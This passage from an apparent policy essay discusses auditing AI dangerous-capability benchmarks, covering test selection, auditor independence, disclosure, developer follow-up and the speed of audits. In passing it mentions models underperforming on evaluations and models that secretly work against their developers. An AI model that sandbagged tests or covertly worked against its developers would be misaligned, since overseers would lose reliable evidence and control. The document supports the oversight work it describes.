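One recommendation is to start with cheap tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are unclear, saturated or worrying. For example, three tests are relevant to whether an attacker could use a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, directs the model to sections of code that contain planted flaws. BountyBench is more realistic but harder to set up, and CyberGym covers more flaws but seems to cost the most to run. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval at first. A model that fails with so much help is unlikely to succeed without it, though a pass would be only weak evidence of danger.

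HonestCyberEval and ProtocolQA both use planted errors, but failing ProtocolQA is less informative because it may be harder than real troubleshooting in some ways. HonestCyberEval is clearly easier than the real task because it tells the model where to look. Mougan and colleagues compare their three tests without quantifying how informative each one is, and say that researchers still need to develop ways to do this.

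Reversible precautions require more evidence than further tests do, because precautions affect users. The developer should be able to describe a plausible route to serious harm and show that its tests don't rule that route out, but it doesn't need to show that the harm is likely. It should also set a date for reviewing the precautions. Otherwise a temporary measure, such as a filter, can stay in place indefinitely because nobody has a reason to reconsider it.

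Ruling out danger is even harder. The developer needs to test the model on a task that is essential to an attack, with strong elicitation and good reason to think that the model wasn't underperforming. It must also consider other ways the model could help an attacker. A score far below a well-chosen threshold can help show that the model isn't dangerous, but a score just below expert level is very weak evidence of this.

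Measures that sacrifice large benefits or can't be reversed need the strongest evidence. These include a permanent ban on a useful kind of model and the publication of a model's weights, which the developer can't undo. Before imposing such a ban, a government should have evidence from studies of what people can do with these models, and reason to think milder measures would fail. Before publishing weights, a developer should rule out danger even from attackers who remove the safeguards and train the model further.

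This order is only a default. If a possible harm is catastrophic, even a small chance of it might justify an expensive measure before anyone has good evidence. Whoever makes that argument should state the probability and size of the harm they assume, so that an auditor can check whether the decision depends more on the benchmark or on those two numbers.

### Who should audit, and what they need to see

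Developers know their models best but have an interest in what an audit finds. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

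These conditions are sensible, but they don't cover every conflict of interest. SecureBio, for example, built VCT, so somebody else should audit how much a developer relies on VCT scores. Huo (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that many questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

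A reviewer's right to publish matters as much as its access to information. An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Readers had to take more on trust than under the terms of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For that review, METR saw a private version of the report and a lot of other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on anything missing.

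OpenAI's terms for publishing evaluations of GPT-5 were stricter for the most useful evidence, the findings that arrived in time to affect the release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from confidential access before release, but not to publish findings from independent tests of the released model.

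To audit either of the two arguments above properly, an outsider would need the model's individual answers as well as its average score. They would also need to know which version the developer tested, how many attempts and how much computing it allowed, and whether it had trained the model on similar questions. The human experts' individual scores would show how much the threshold depends on one or two people. The auditor should also ask about tests that the developer ran but left out of its report.

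Published reports don't always contain such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. A standard like this makes omissions easier to spot, though it can't show whether the disclosures are true. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a company's system card is good evidence of the procedure the company says it followed, but not independent evidence that its model is safer than others.

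Some secrecy is reasonable on both sides. The developer may not want to reveal its model's weights or training methods, and the auditor may not want to hand over unpublished questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats these concerns as a central obstacle to testing proprietary models.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust an audit. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level, with more access and a broader review, as a near-term goal for leading developers. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

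More access doesn't guarantee a better audit, as Brookings points out in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An auditor could spend months inside a company and never test the assumption on which a release depends. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo is concerned with models that secretly work against their developers, but the same approach would suit benchmarks. The developer would have to commit to a claim, such as that a low ProtocolQA score rules out meaningful help to novices, and the auditor would look for the evidence most likely to disprove it.

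### Whether developers act on the findings

The best figures on what happens after an outside evaluation come from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about leading models in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response on the public record.

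Developers may have acted on some of the other 86% of findings. The study counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company publicly described it and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore be counted the same as one that did nothing. OpenAI's fix for the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening is too recent for the study, but a fix like it would count only if OpenAI had publicly described it and credited SecureBio.

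Still, a company that wants credit for responding can easily publish a sentence about it, so the low number is a bad sign. The public also can't rely on repairs that nobody can verify. Governments also did little. The Belfer Center study found some policy response to 40 of 211 findings about possible hazards, and only one case involved binding action. It suggests borrowing from industries such as food, drugs and aviation, which have formal procedures for responding to a problem and following up.

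Before a benchmark audit, the developer could agree to answer each finding by a set date. It could answer by fixing the argument, changing the decision or explaining publicly why it disagrees. The auditor could then check each answer and publish the result.

The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluation organisations have the burden of proof backwards, because they let companies proceed until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. This criticism is fair wherever a developer can release a model after an inconclusive audit. Under the procedure here, by contrast, a developer that wants to do without safeguards has to defend every inference from its low score, and its case fails if it merely assumes one of them. But an auditor can't make the developer wait for the verdict without a law, a contract or a binding company policy.

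### Audits and the pace of releases

Audits may also be too slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, but the review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning loses much of its value if outsiders can confirm it only after almost four months. New models can arrive sooner than that, as when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about two months apart.

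Some audits can be quicker. Published evidence is enough to show that the two arguments about Astra fail, so an auditor who knew the field could find the faulty inferences without running new tests. Much of the work can also be reused for the next model. For example, the claim that a novice needs less help than a top scientist can give doesn't depend on which model OpenAI is releasing. The auditor can keep that analysis and check what has changed, such as the elicitation, the training data or the scores on other tests.

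Collecting new evidence about people is the slow part. No developer can run a large laboratory trial for every release if each trial takes a team more than a year. If the missing evidence matters and there's no time to collect it, the auditor should leave the grade at "assumed", and the developer should choose a decision that doesn't depend on that evidence. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, this could mean releasing it with filters and loosening them if a later trial is reassuring. The filters need testing too, but that takes much less time than training novices in a laboratory.

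Even a short audit can lose a developer customers if a competitor releases first. This is a reason to require the same audit of every leading developer and to start it before training ends. The auditor can write out the claims and assumptions during development, then add the scores when they arrive.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights would need to complete the audit before release, however long that takes, because it can't add filters afterwards.
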